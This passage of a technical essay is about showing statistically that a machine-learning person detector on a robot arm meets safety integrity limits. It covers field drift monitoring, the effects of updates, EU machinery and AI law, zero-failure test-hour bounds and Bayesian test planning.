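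A second sensor can reveal misses that no test target represents. If a laser scanner at the edge of the cell detects a person and the classifier does not, the software can store the images for someone to review, which is necessary because the scanner also reacts to pallets and vehicles. But if both sensors miss the same person, the software has no disagreement to record, and in a two-channel system these shared misses become dangerous failures. Counting disagreements therefore shows whether one channel is getting worse but does not measure the failure rate of the pair.

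Other monitors try to detect problems from the images alone. A detector of unfamiliar input compares each image, or the network's internal response to it, with the training data and raises an alarm when they differ too much. *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020) trained a second network to predict the mAP of a car's object detector over ten consecutive images and to warn when it fell below a threshold. Neither method needs correct labels during operation, which makes both practical. But the monitor is also a learned function, so conditions that cause errors in the object detector may cause errors in the monitor too. Designers also have to count the monitor's false alarms, because it checks up to 36,000 images an hour.

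### Detecting a slow increase with CUSUM

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a method from factory quality control, can detect slow deterioration by adding up small excesses over time, even if no single week is alarming. Suppose the robot's camera and scanner normally disagree about a person twice a week. Each week the software adds the number of disagreements to a running total, subtracts three, and sets the total back to zero if it is negative. A total above five triggers an investigation.

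If the counts in eight successive weeks are 2, 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, 4 and 5, the chart's total stays at zero for four weeks, then rises to 1, 3, 4 and 6, and the chart gives an alarm in week eight. No single week's count would justify an alarm, since five or more disagreements occur by chance about once in nineteen weeks. If the disagreements follow a Poisson process, the chart with these settings gives a false alarm about once in eight years and detects a doubling of the rate after about six weeks on average.

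By then the classifier has missed about 25 people whom the scanner detected. The method works here because the classifier is fairly poor. With two disagreements in 1,680 encounters a week, it misses one person in 840. If it missed only one in 100,000, a single arm would need about fourteen years to collect 25 misses after its miss rate doubled. A thousand arms would collect them in about five days, but their combined count would show only changes that affect many arms, not the effect of contractors in one hall.

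### What field counts can show

If the failure rate of a thousand arms at the PL d limit doubles, the expected number of dangerous failures rises from about nine a year to about eighteen. A manufacturer that investigates whenever a year brings fifteen or more would do so needlessly about once in thirty years at the old rate. After the doubling, it would have about a three in four chance of starting an investigation based on the first year's count.

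These chances assume that somebody notices and reports every failure. If the arm is at the far end of its travel when the classifier misses a person, nobody is hurt and there may be no record. If people report only one failure in ten, a fleet operating exactly at the limit has a 42% chance of a year with no reports, so a manufacturer who takes the absence of complaints as proof of PL d could easily be wrong.

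A single arm's failure record provides practically no information about its rate of dangerous failures. An arm at the permitted limit averages 0.009 dangerous failures a year, so it will almost certainly have none in a given year. Even an arm with a hundred times the permitted rate has a 42% chance of a year without a dangerous failure.

Late detections are much more common than missed encounters. Software can record how many images the classifier needs to recognise each person. At ten encounters an hour, one arm produces 87,600 values a year. If the arm still stops in time when the classifier recognises a person in the tenth image, a growing share of people recognised only in the eighth or ninth is an early sign that performance is declining. But the record leaves out people whom the classifier never recognises, so it cannot replace the comparison with a second sensor.

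### Evidence after an update

Test results apply only to the model that was tested. Retraining a classifier changes its parameters, which can change its miss rate in any situation. Suppose the old model missed ten of 10,000 recorded encounters and the new one misses six. The overall miss rate has fallen, but four of the six may be people whom the old model recognised. If those four were kneeling to clear jams, the update has made the arm more dangerous for workers doing that job.

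Frequent updates keep any version from building up a long operating record. A thousand arms with four updates a year run each version for about 2.2 million hours. Even with no dangerous failures in that time, the 95% upper confidence bound on the dangerous failure rate is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is still above the PL d limit. Ten years of faultless operation would total 88 million hours, spread over forty models that each ran for three months. Adding up these hours as if one model had run them assumes that the updates changed nothing. Bayesian methods can give the earlier hours partial weight if there are reasons to expect the versions to behave similarly.

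Recorded encounters keep much of their value when the model is replaced. A developer can run the new model on all of them overnight and examine each person whom the old model recognised and the new one misses. The test is fair only if the new model was not trained on these recordings. Developers tend to retrain on the encounters that went wrong in the field, and good results on those encounters are then no evidence of how the model will perform on new people. The recordings also become less useful after a change of camera type or exposure software, because they no longer match what the classifier receives.

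Before an update takes control of the arm, it can also run alongside the old model without affecting the contactor, so nobody depends on it yet. In one week, a thousand arms supply about 1.7 million encounters for comparing the two models. Installing the update on a few machines first then limits the harm from faults that appear only when the new model is in control. If an update goes to all machines at once, a fault in it affects every site, like a common-cause failure.

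### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires systems that the act classes as high-risk to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Robustness may be achieved through redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. The article sets no failure rate, so a provider could meet the duty to declare accuracy by giving an error rate per image, from which a plant could not tell how often the system will fail to detect a person.

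Article 15 does not apply directly to the robot arm. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, amended the AI Act to move machinery into Section B of Annex I, alongside trains and cars. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that only a few articles apply to high-risk systems in Section B products, and Article 15 is not among them. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk body, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the Machinery Regulation has become the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

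The European Commission must now add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a legal instrument that the Commission adopts itself. These requirements must reflect Article 15 of the AI Act and the Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
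| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in Section A products, such as lifts |
| By 2 August 2028 | AI requirements added to the Machinery Regulation |

Until standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the new requirements.

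Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises moving machinery to Section B because this leaves machinery without equivalent AI rules in the meantime. Its example is a forklift whose emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why. The criticism of the gap is fair, but the move is not the main cause, because the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's duties for Section A products to August 2028, a year later than originally planned. If the Commission meets its deadline, machinery will have its own requirements by then.

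### The Machinery Regulation

The EU Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), already contains several requirements relevant to drift and updates. Protective measures must aim to eliminate risk throughout the machine's foreseeable lifetime. Where applicable, users must be able to test the safety functions, and the manufacturer must supply any special equipment needed for the tests, which could include a test dummy. The machine must identify its installed safety software and keep evidence of changes to it. The manufacturer must also enable a five-year log for each version of the safety software uploaded after sale.

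The manufacturer also has to set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. This rules out a classifier that retrains itself on the factory floor without safeguards.

Systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy must also record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for one year. Under the regulation, this data may be used only to prove conformity to an authority that gives reasons for its request, so it would not automatically help the forklift driver in Social Europe's example. Safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning must be assessed by a third party, as a European Parliament summary confirms.

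Whether a classifier with fixed parameters counts as self-evolving is disputed. Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* argues that it may, if its training enables it to respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek sells testing services and would gain from this broad reading. The ordinary meaning of "evolving" favours a narrower one, since a classifier with fixed parameters always gives the same output for the same image. Under the narrow reading, the robot's camera would still be a protective device for detecting people, but the manufacturer could assess it without a third party if harmonised standards covered all the relevant requirements. A manufacturer who wants to avoid the legal risk can still choose third-party assessment.

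The regulation defines a "substantial modification", which may be digital, as a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and that makes certain additional protective measures necessary. A planned quarterly update therefore falls outside the definition, even if the new model misses more people than the old one. This makes the definition too narrow to determine when a manufacturer should test again.

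The AI Act applies a different test to products that remain directly under it, such as lifts. If a type and model is lawfully on the market before the high-risk duties begin, further units can enter the market without new certification as long as the design stays the same. If the design changes significantly, all the duties apply. The recital that explains this rule leaves open whether retraining the same network on new images is a significant change.

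## How many hours of testing would prove a very low rate?

Ten passed runs on a test track could not rule out a failure probability as high as 26% per run. The same reasoning gives the number of failure-free hours needed to support a claim of one dangerous failure in a million hours.

A function with a constant rate λ gets through t hours without a dangerous failure with probability e^(−λt). Suppose its rate is exactly at the limit L. If the tester accepts at most a 5% chance that such a function passes by luck, then

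e^(−Lt) = 0.05, so t = −ln(0.05) / L ≈ 3 / L

A function with a higher rate is even less likely to pass. After 3/L hours without a dangerous failure, the tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below L. Here, 95% confidence means that the test would wrongly accept a function with a rate of L or higher at most one time in twenty, not that this particular function has a 95% probability of meeting the limit.

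| Limit per hour | Level | Failure-free hours | Device-years | Encounters at ten an hour | Time with 1,000 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | PL b | 300,000 | 34 | 3 million | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | PL d | 3 million | 342 | 30 million | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | PL e, SIL 3 | 30 million | 3,420 | 300 million | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | 300 million | 34,200 | 3 billion | 34 years |

*Failure-free testing needed for 95% confidence.*

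Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases the factor from 3 to 4.6, which makes the test about 1.5 times as long, while a limit ten times lower makes it ten times as long. If the designer reserves half of L for the hardware, the classifier must meet L/2, which doubles its test time.

The hours in the table do not depend on the demand rate, but the required number of encounters does. If only one person per eight-hour shift comes near the arm, 375,000 encounters are enough for PL d instead of 30 million, though they would still take three million hours to occur without being staged.

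A four-month test with a thousand arms looks affordable, but all the arms have to run the same model in comparable surroundings. Something other than the camera also has to protect people during the test, because nobody knows yet whether the camera can.

### The chance that a good function passes

A test with one failure can still support the claim, but it has to run longer. If the failure rate is exactly L, the probability of at most one failure in t hours is e^(−Lt)(1 + Lt). Setting this to 5% gives t = 4.74/L. With two failures, the required time is 6.30/L.

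For the manufacturer, the bigger difficulty is that a function that meets the limit can easily fail the test. In the zero-failure test, a function exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time. One with half the permitted rate passes 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it 74%. For a 90% chance of passing, the rate λ has to satisfy

e^(−3λ/L) = 0.9, so λ ≈ L / 28

An arm that needs PL d would have to achieve 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, which is in the PL e range, merely to have good prospects of proving PL d. A longer test that tolerates some failures reduces this margin:

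| Failures allowed | Test hours | Device-years at PL d | How far below the limit the rate must be for a 90% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 / L | 342 | 28 times |
| 1 | 4.74 / L | 542 | 8.9 times |
| 2 | 6.30 / L | 719 | 5.7 times |
| 5 | 10.5 / L | 1,200 | 3.3 times |
| 17 | 25.5 / L | 2,910 | 2.0 times |

The tester has to choose a row before the test starts. If the tester plans for no failures but extends the test to 4.74/L after the first failure and to 6.30/L after the second, a function at the limit has a 9% chance of passing instead of 5%, so the result no longer has 95% confidence.

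### Flight computers

Aircraft engineers faced much stricter requirements than PL d. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses the example of a flight computer that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight, or one failure in 10¹⁰ hours on average. A single test unit would take about 1.14 million years on average to fail, and ten thousand units running side by side would take about 114 years to produce their first failure.

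Ending the test at the first failure is also unreliable, because in their calculation such a test accepts a computer with ten times the intended failure rate more than half the time. Reducing this risk to about 1%, with a 5% risk of rejecting a good computer, requires running the test until the third failure, which takes 342 years on average with 10,000 units. A tester could stop once the units had run for a total of 8.2 × 10⁹ hours with fewer than three failures, but that still takes 93 years.

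Butler and Finelli also examine whether a developer could extrapolate from the progress of debugging. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If this trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the flight requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

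Redundancy does not avoid the problem, because testing can easily miss rare joint failures. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing has a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. An engineer might then assume the programs fail independently and claim a joint rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, a thousand times too low.

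These calculations assume a constant failure probability per input and a budget that rarely allows more than ten test units. The second assumption is too pessimistic for the robot arm, because cameras are cheaper than flight computers. Butler and Finelli also consider testing infeasible only for rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour. PL d is above that range and PL e begins at its edge, so their argument shows how quickly the amount of testing needed grows at lower rates, but not that testing a robot arm to PL d is impossible.

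### What failure-free hours say about the next hours

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approach the problem from the observer's side. They use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and start with an observer who knows nothing about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should expect another t hours without a failure with probability

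t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The system therefore has a 50% chance of running without failure for another period as long as the test. Without other evidence, an observer needs to have seen 10⁹ failure-free hours to conclude that the chance of another 10⁹ is 50%.

According to the formula, three million failure-free hours imply a 94% chance that a single robot arm will run continuously for twenty years without a dangerous failure. For a fleet of a thousand arms, the chance of getting through the next year without one is only 25%.

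An observer with good prior reasons for confidence needs fewer hours of testing, but the claim then depends mostly on those reasons. In one example, an observer tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. The test supports that conclusion only if the observer essentially believed it before testing began.

A good track record gives less support than one might expect. If a company's last ten products all met their requirement, the same kind of calculation gives a probability of 11 in 12, or 92%, that the next one will too. This figure also assumes the new product is comparable to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software products.

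Data from a command and control system also showed diminishing returns from fixing faults. After 40 failures and corrections, the system had run for a total of 22 times the average time to failure it had reached by then. After 130, the total was 70 times the average reached by then. Large faults appear first, and those that remain are harder to find and improve reliability less when removed.

One can dispute how the formula represents complete ignorance, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that no other choice closes a gap of several orders of magnitude. Later writers often credited them with a hard limit on what testing can support, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject this reading in their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They argue that what a test can support depends on the system, the available evidence and the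 budget, and that a limit common to all systems would be absurd.

### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) made the argument widely known. US traffic at the time caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a test fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This figure comes from the zero-failure bound, with miles in place of hours. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

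Estimating the death rate takes more driving than showing that it is below a limit. An estimate accurate to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet, to collect.

At 25 mph, the human benchmark corresponds to 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, which is between the limits for PL d and PL e. The calculation assumes a constant rate, unchanged software, and test miles that resemble ordinary driving. The 12.5-year figure also depends on the size of the fleet. Ten thousand cars would cover the distance in 46 days, but putting that many driverless cars on public roads would amount to releasing the system before testing was finished.

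### Hours that count for less

All of these calculations treat the test as a series of independent trials drawn from real use. Camera recordings rarely meet that condition.

Suppose a developer reports three million images of people without a miss. Consecutive images are not independent, so at 200 images per encounter, the three million images amount to only 15,000 separate trials. The confidence bound on the miss rate is then 2 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter, rather than the 10⁻⁶ that would result from treating every image as a separate trial. At ten encounters an hour, this bound is 2,000 times what PL d permits.

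Encounters can also repeat each other. If the same fifty employees account for all 30 million encounters, the test is good evidence about those fifty in their usual clothes. But even if those employees were a random sample of the population, the classifier could still be unable to recognise up to 6% of other people.

Each condition with its own limit needs its own test hours. The invented specification for the robot arm had three light conditions in which the arm may run, each with a limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour. Proving that the arm meets all three limits takes about 1,030 device-years. Low sun occurs in only 5% of operating hours, so arms that only record their normal work would need 6,840 device-years to collect enough low-sun hours. The manufacturer also has to pass three tests instead of one. For a 90% chance of passing all three without a failure, the rate in each condition has to be 85 times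 lower than the limit.

The mix of situations in a test matters as much as the number of hours. Suppose people who kneel to clear a jam make up 10% of real encounters but only 1% of those in the test. A test of 30 million encounters without a miss then includes 300,000 kneeling people, which bounds their miss probability at 10⁻⁵. At 10% of real encounters, they could contribute 10⁻⁶ misses per encounter, ten times the PL d allowance. Giving the kneeling encounters more weight corrects the estimate but adds no evidence about them.

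### Errors in the labels

Testers count errors by comparing the classifier's output with labels, which people usually assign by hand. If one label in a thousand is wrong, a test set of a million images contains about a thousand wrong labels. A classifier that errs on only one of those images would still have a measured error rate of about 0.1%, because nearly all the counted errors would come from wrong labels. The measured rate would stay at about 0.1% even if the classifier erred ten times more or less often.

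Some labeling mistakes look like classifier errors. If an annotator marks a coat on a hook as a person and the classifier correctly reports nobody, the comparison records a missed detection. Reviewers can find these cases by rechecking every disagreement. Thirty million encounters with one label each would produce about 30,000 disagreements, which would take 500 hours to review at one minute per disagreement.

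Other wrong labels hide errors, and reviewing disagreements does not find them. If the annotator and the classifier both overlook a person in grey overalls in front of a grey conveyor, the comparison records a correct result. If their misses were independent, annotators who miss one person in a thousand would hide only a thousandth of the classifier's misses. But both are more likely to miss people who are hard to see. In the worst case, the classifier misses exactly the people the annotators missed, and its true miss rate is one in a thousand although the test shows no misses.

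The confidence bound therefore cannot fall below the share of people the labels may have missed, however long the test runs. For PL d at ten encounters an hour, that share has to be well below one in ten million, and it is hard to believe that human annotators miss so few. A second annotator helps only with errors that the two do not share. A source of truth that does not depend on the image, such as a radio tag on each person's clothing, avoids the shared errors, but the tags have to be reliable and everyone has to wear one.

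Littlewood and Strigini observed the same shift for ordinary software. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt is now about the test equipment and the oracle, which decides whether an output was correct.

### Whether a test set can ever be large enough

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) argues that for most image classifiers no number of test images is enough, because of how developers obtain the images. A developer typically chooses categories, searches the internet or takes photographs, and stops when each category is full. Survey researchers call this quota sampling. It is not random, so the usual confidence intervals do not apply.

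Their argument uses a formula from survey statistics. Let f be the share of all possible images that the test set contains, σ the standard deviation of the classifier's correctness from image to image (at most 0.5), and ρ the correlation between an image's being in the test set and the classifier's being right about it. Then

typical error of the measured accuracy = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Random sampling keeps the correlation ρ close to zero. Goldman and Tsotsos assume a correlation of 0.1, which social scientists regard as small. If the test set contains half of all possible images, the typical error is then at most 0.1 × 1 × 0.5, or five percentage points. A random sample of 100 images would be as accurate. With 10²⁰ possible images, half would be 5 × 10¹⁹, more than anyone will ever collect.

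This number depends heavily on the assumed correlation, and Goldman and Tsotsos concede that nobody knows what correlation is typical for image collections. A correlation of 0.1 is impossible for a very reliable classifier. If the classifier is wrong about one image in a million, σ is 0.001, and the correlation would be only 0.001 even if all the misclassified images were in the half that the developer left out. The calculation therefore describes a mediocre classifier and cannot be used to set a number of images for a safety function.

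The underlying objection still applies to rare errors, even without the formula. If the collection leaves out one encounter in a thousand, the classifier may fail in all of those encounters without failing once in the test. This can happen at the robot arm if somebody switches off the recording whenever mechanics service the cell. More recordings of the same kind do not help. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a survey in which 250,000 respondents who were not a random sample gave an estimate no more accurate than ten randomly chosen people would have given.

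They also allow an exception that matters for machinery. If a hospital keeps every X-ray it takes in a year, and its images change little from year to year, the collection can serve as a random sample for that hospital, but not for others. A fixed camera above a robot arm can likewise record every encounter for a year, which a car maker cannot do for every road its customers will drive on. The recordings are a sound basis for estimating the miss rate at that arm, within limits set by the number of encounters and the labels.

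Goldman and Tsotsos recommend examining how a classifier reaches its decisions instead of relying on its accuracy. This may reveal that a classifier recognises ships by the water around them. But it does not produce a failure rate, so it cannot show whether the classifier meets a PFH limit.

### Computing the number of tests from a model of the operating conditions

When testers cannot record everything, they can try to describe the operating conditions and how often each occurs, then draw the tests from that description. Wiesbrock (2026) develops this approach for driverless trains in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*.

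In an introductory example, a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on 900 cats and 100 dogs, 86% on 100 cats and 900 dogs, and 90.7% on Germany's actual mix of about four cats to three dogs.

The method starts with an ontology, a structured list of everything that can occur and its properties. For the trains, the list includes the type of line, curves, signals, crossing roads and weather. The modeller then enters how often each value occurs, such as 10% of lines being urban and 40% carrying freight. Many properties depend on one another. For example, snow doesn't fall on hot days, and high-speed lines have few sharp curves. There are too many combinations to enter a probability for each, so the modeller describes each dependency with a simple function and states how loosely it holds. An algorithm then finds a joint distribution that follows these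 functions as closely as the entered frequencies allow.

A computer draws random test cases from the finished model, for example a curved regional line in rain with a signal on the left. Simulation software or a recording team then has to produce images of these cases. The tester can also assign existing test images to the model's classes and reweight the results, although this changes their statistical significance.

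Wiesbrock gives two formulas for the number of tests. The first uses a normal approximation around the measured failure rate. It breaks down when a test produces no failures, because the interval then has zero width and the required number of tests is zero. The second assumes that the true failure probability is about half the permitted value p₀. With a 10% risk of rejecting such a system and a 5% risk of accepting one at p₀, it gives

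number of tests ≈ 26 / p₀

For the robot arm at PL d, p₀ is 10⁻⁷ per encounter, so the tester needs 260 million encounters, or about 2,970 device-years at ten encounters an hour. This is close to the figure for 17 allowed failures in the table above. The model of the operating conditions makes the tests representative but does not reduce their number. Wiesbrock acknowledges that labelled data on this scale takes a long time to produce and recommends combining the method with simulation.

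The model also lets testers check a separate limit for each group of people. In an example from Wiesbrock, a system must not miss more than one person in 10⁸, whatever their skin colour. The tester fixes the skin colour and draws all other properties from the model at that group's frequencies. If the system misses no one, this takes 300 million encounters per group.

The result can only be as good as the assumed frequencies. If people kneel at the arm twice as often as the model assumes, the system will miss kneeling people twice as often as estimated, and the plant can correct the estimate by counting how often people kneel. But if the modeller forgot that people kneel at all, the computer never draws a test with a kneeling person, and no number of tests will reveal the error.

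Wiesbrock also wants the modeller to subdivide the classes until the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within a class, but admits that this is hardly achievable in practice. A class such as "person in work clothes" can contain both people the classifier always recognises and people it never recognises. Random draws within the class solve this only if the simulation varies the clothes as they vary in real life, but it contains only the clothes that somebody thought to model.

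## What can replace some of those hours?

Proving PL d from operating hours alone takes three million hours without a failure. Each method below needs fewer hours because it assumes something that the omitted hours would have shown, so the reduction is only as well justified as the assumption.

### Staged demands

Where people rarely come near a machine, the monitored area is empty for most of a long test. A tester can avoid the wait by sending people into the area on purpose. Dividing the hourly failure limit by the demand rate, in encounters per hour, gives the permitted probability of missing an encounter. By the zero-failure bound, the number of test encounters needed is three divided by that probability, and the system must detect the person in every one.

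Suppose a robot arm behind a locked door has a limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, and its safety function faces one demand every 100 hours. The permitted miss probability is then 10⁻⁴, so 30,000 test demands are enough. That many demands would take three million hours to occur in normal operation, but a tester who stages one a minute needs only 500 hours.

| Demand rate | Permitted miss probability | Encounters without a miss | Time at one staged encounter a minute |
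|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 hours | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| One in 100 hours | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 500 hours |
| One an hour | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 5.7 years |
| Ten an hour | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 57 years |

*Limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, 95% confidence.*

Staging encounters works well when they are rare, as at the top of the table, and hardly at all when they are frequent, as at the bottom. A plant can move up the table by making physical changes to the hall instead of changing the software. If a barrier along the walkway cuts encounters from ten an hour to one in 100 hours, the test shrinks by a factor of 1,000.

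Staged encounters must resemble real ones very closely for the test result to be valid. If the test leaves out a group that makes up one in 1,000 real encounters, such as people who crawl under a conveyor, and the classifier misses all of them, those misses alone make the true miss probability ten times the permitted 10⁻⁴. Staging also compresses time, so it cannot show problems that develop with use, such as loose camera mounts and dirty lenses. These need their own checks and their own share of the limit.

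### Bayesian test planning for sensors

A Bayesian calculation treats the failure rate as an uncertain quantity, starts from a probability distribution for it (the prior) and revises that distribution with the test result. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, worked this out for the lidar and radar sensors of cars. Their prior has two parameters, which one can read as a errors in b hours of earlier testing. After x errors in t hours of new testing, the best estimate of the rate is

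(a + x) / (b + t)

For a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, they need 19.2 million hours without an error to be 95% sure that a single sensor meets it, about 11 million fewer than the 30 million given by the zero-failure bound. The difference comes entirely from their prior, a standard one for complete ignorance with a = 0.5 and b = 0. Another defensible prior for complete ignorance, with a = 1 and b = 0, gives 30 million hours again.

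Real prior knowledge reduces the required failure-free hours one for one. If a developer of the robot arm can credibly claim prior knowledge equivalent to a million failure-free hours (a = 1, b = 1 million), two million more are needed for PL d, but the claim is difficult to justify.

Berk and colleagues prefer this approach because engineers often misread the classical result. If only 20 of 100 systems submitted for testing meet their limit, and half of these fail the test by bad luck, ten good systems pass. A test with 95% confidence also wrongly accepts 5% of the other 80, which is four systems. Nearly 30% of the accepted systems therefore exceed the limit.

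The plan divides the hours by how often each type of weather occurs. In their invented region it is sunny 65% of the time, rainy 15%, cloudy 15% and snowy 5%, so 960,000 of the 19.2 million hours must be in snow. This division supports a claim only about the average error rate across all weather. By the same formula, 960,000 hours without an error show only that the rate in snow is below 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, twenty times the limit.

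Berk and colleagues account for persistent errors by counting runs of errors instead of single errors. The rate of runs of at least j errors equals the rate of runs of at least j − 1 errors times the probability that such a run continues. The earlier comparison of independent and persistent misses at the robot arm showed how much that probability matters. Counting long runs directly requires no assumption about independence between images, but long runs are rare in a good system, so observing them takes a long time.

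The study considers three identical sensors with a majority vote and a system limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the sensors' errors are independent, each sensor may err once in 20 hours, and 40 hours of testing are enough. The required testing rises to 5,900 hours if the errors have a correlation of 10⁻⁴, and to 19.2 million hours if they are fully dependent.

These 40 hours do not include any evidence of independence. As with two channels, confirming independence takes about as much testing as confirming the whole system. Berk and colleagues concede that the problem shifts to demonstrating a low correlation, which they expect to require more driving.

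### Conservative Bayesian inference

A complete prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and no assessor knows enough to do that. When a test produces few or no failures, the invented part of the prior can decide the result. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which requires the assessor to make only statements that evidence can support.

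The assessor states a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below an ambitious target ε, and a floor that no real system can beat. Infinitely many priors agree with these statements. The method searches all of them for the one that gives the least confidence after the test, and reports that value. For a test without failures, the worst prior puts probability θ on the target itself and the rest just above the limit L. Solved for 95% confidence, this gives

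hours needed ≈ ln(19 × (1 − θ) / θ) / (L − ε)

In the paper's worked example, a classical test needs 275 million miles without a death to show that driverless cars are no worse than human drivers. With the paper's method, an assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs only 69 million miles, while one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

Applied to the robot arm at PL d, with a target a hundred times below the limit, the formula gives:

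| Prior probability that the rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence in PL d |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million |
| 50% | 3.0 million |
| 80% | 1.6 million |
| 90% | 0.75 million |
| 95% | none |

Strong prior evidence cuts the test to a quarter of its length. In the last row, the assessor starts out 95% sure, so the conclusion rests on the prior and needs nothing from the test. That prior must be based on something other than failure-free hours. Zhao and colleagues suggest using simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means, and the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. Engineers could make such a case for an arm with a laser scanner behind the classifier. They would struggle to justify a prior of even 90% for an arm that relies on the classifier alone, especially for a rate of one failure in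 100 million hours.

Under this method, the test also cannot support a claim of a failure rate lower than the target. If the assessor has grounds only for a target of 10⁻⁸, no number of failure-free hours justifies claiming 10⁻⁹.

With a floor of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour for the arm and a 90% prior, one dangerous failure raises the requirement from 0.75 million hours to about ten million, twice the 4.74 million of the classical test with one allowed failure. The increase is this large because, under this prior, good systems practically never fail, so a failure is strong evidence that this system is not one of them.

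### Evidence from an earlier version or another site

Zhao and colleagues also extend the method to a new software version or a new city. The assessor adds a probability φ that the new situation is no more dangerous than the old one. After 69 million failure-free miles with the old version, the new version needs no miles of its own if φ is 100%, 19 million if φ is 99%, and about 170 million if φ is 80%. The last figure is higher than the 69 million needed for a fresh start because a fresh start directly assumes 90% confidence that the new version meets the target.

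For a thousand robot arms with quarterly updates, each version collects about 2.2 million hours. With the same target and prior as in the table above, a faultless quarter has the following value for the next version:

| Confidence that the update is no worse | Further failure-free hours for PL d |
|---|---|
| 99% | none |
| 95% | 0.33 million |
| 80% | 1.8 million |

At 80% confidence in the new version, it would be in testing for most of the three months before the next one replaces it. Replaying recorded encounters is one way to raise this confidence, and at 99% no new hours would be needed. An extremely long faultless record for the old version can increase the testing that the new version needs, because it suggests that the old version was exceptional, which makes the small doubt about the new one matter more.

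Evidence from an old site can count for much less at a new one, even when the new site is easier. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a driverless car moved from an area where adverse conditions make up 14% of scenarios to one where they make up 9%. With 90% confidence that the move does no harm, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old area replace about 120 in the new one.

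### The type of error and the doubt about independence

Conservative methods can still mislead when the log is too coarse. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, apply such a method to a classifier that can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. Whether the log distinguishes these two kinds of failure greatly affects the result once a failure has occurred, but has no effect before then.

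In their example, a classifier makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions and then one error. An assessor who knows the error's type, and can state a lowest plausible rate for each type, needs about 10¹³ further correct decisions to restore the earlier confidence, a thousand times as many as an assessor whose log records only "error". If the assessor can state a lowest rate only for both types together, no number of correct decisions restores that confidence, because a reliable classifier might then never make this particular error, and one occurrence counts as proof that the classifier is not reliable. A manufacturer should therefore log missed detections and false alarms separately from the start, because nobody can add the distinction to old records later.

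Salako and Muhammad also examine an assessor who doubts that successive decisions are independent. As failure-free decisions accumulate, the assessor's confidence rises at first but later falls, eventually towards zero. This is because a very long run without failure is as consistent with a poor classifier that has met only easy conditions as with a good one. The remedy is to test in a wider range of conditions, since more hours of the same kind make the problem worse. Their figures are per decision, and they do not convert them to risk per hour, which requires the demand rate.

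### Operational profile and local robustness

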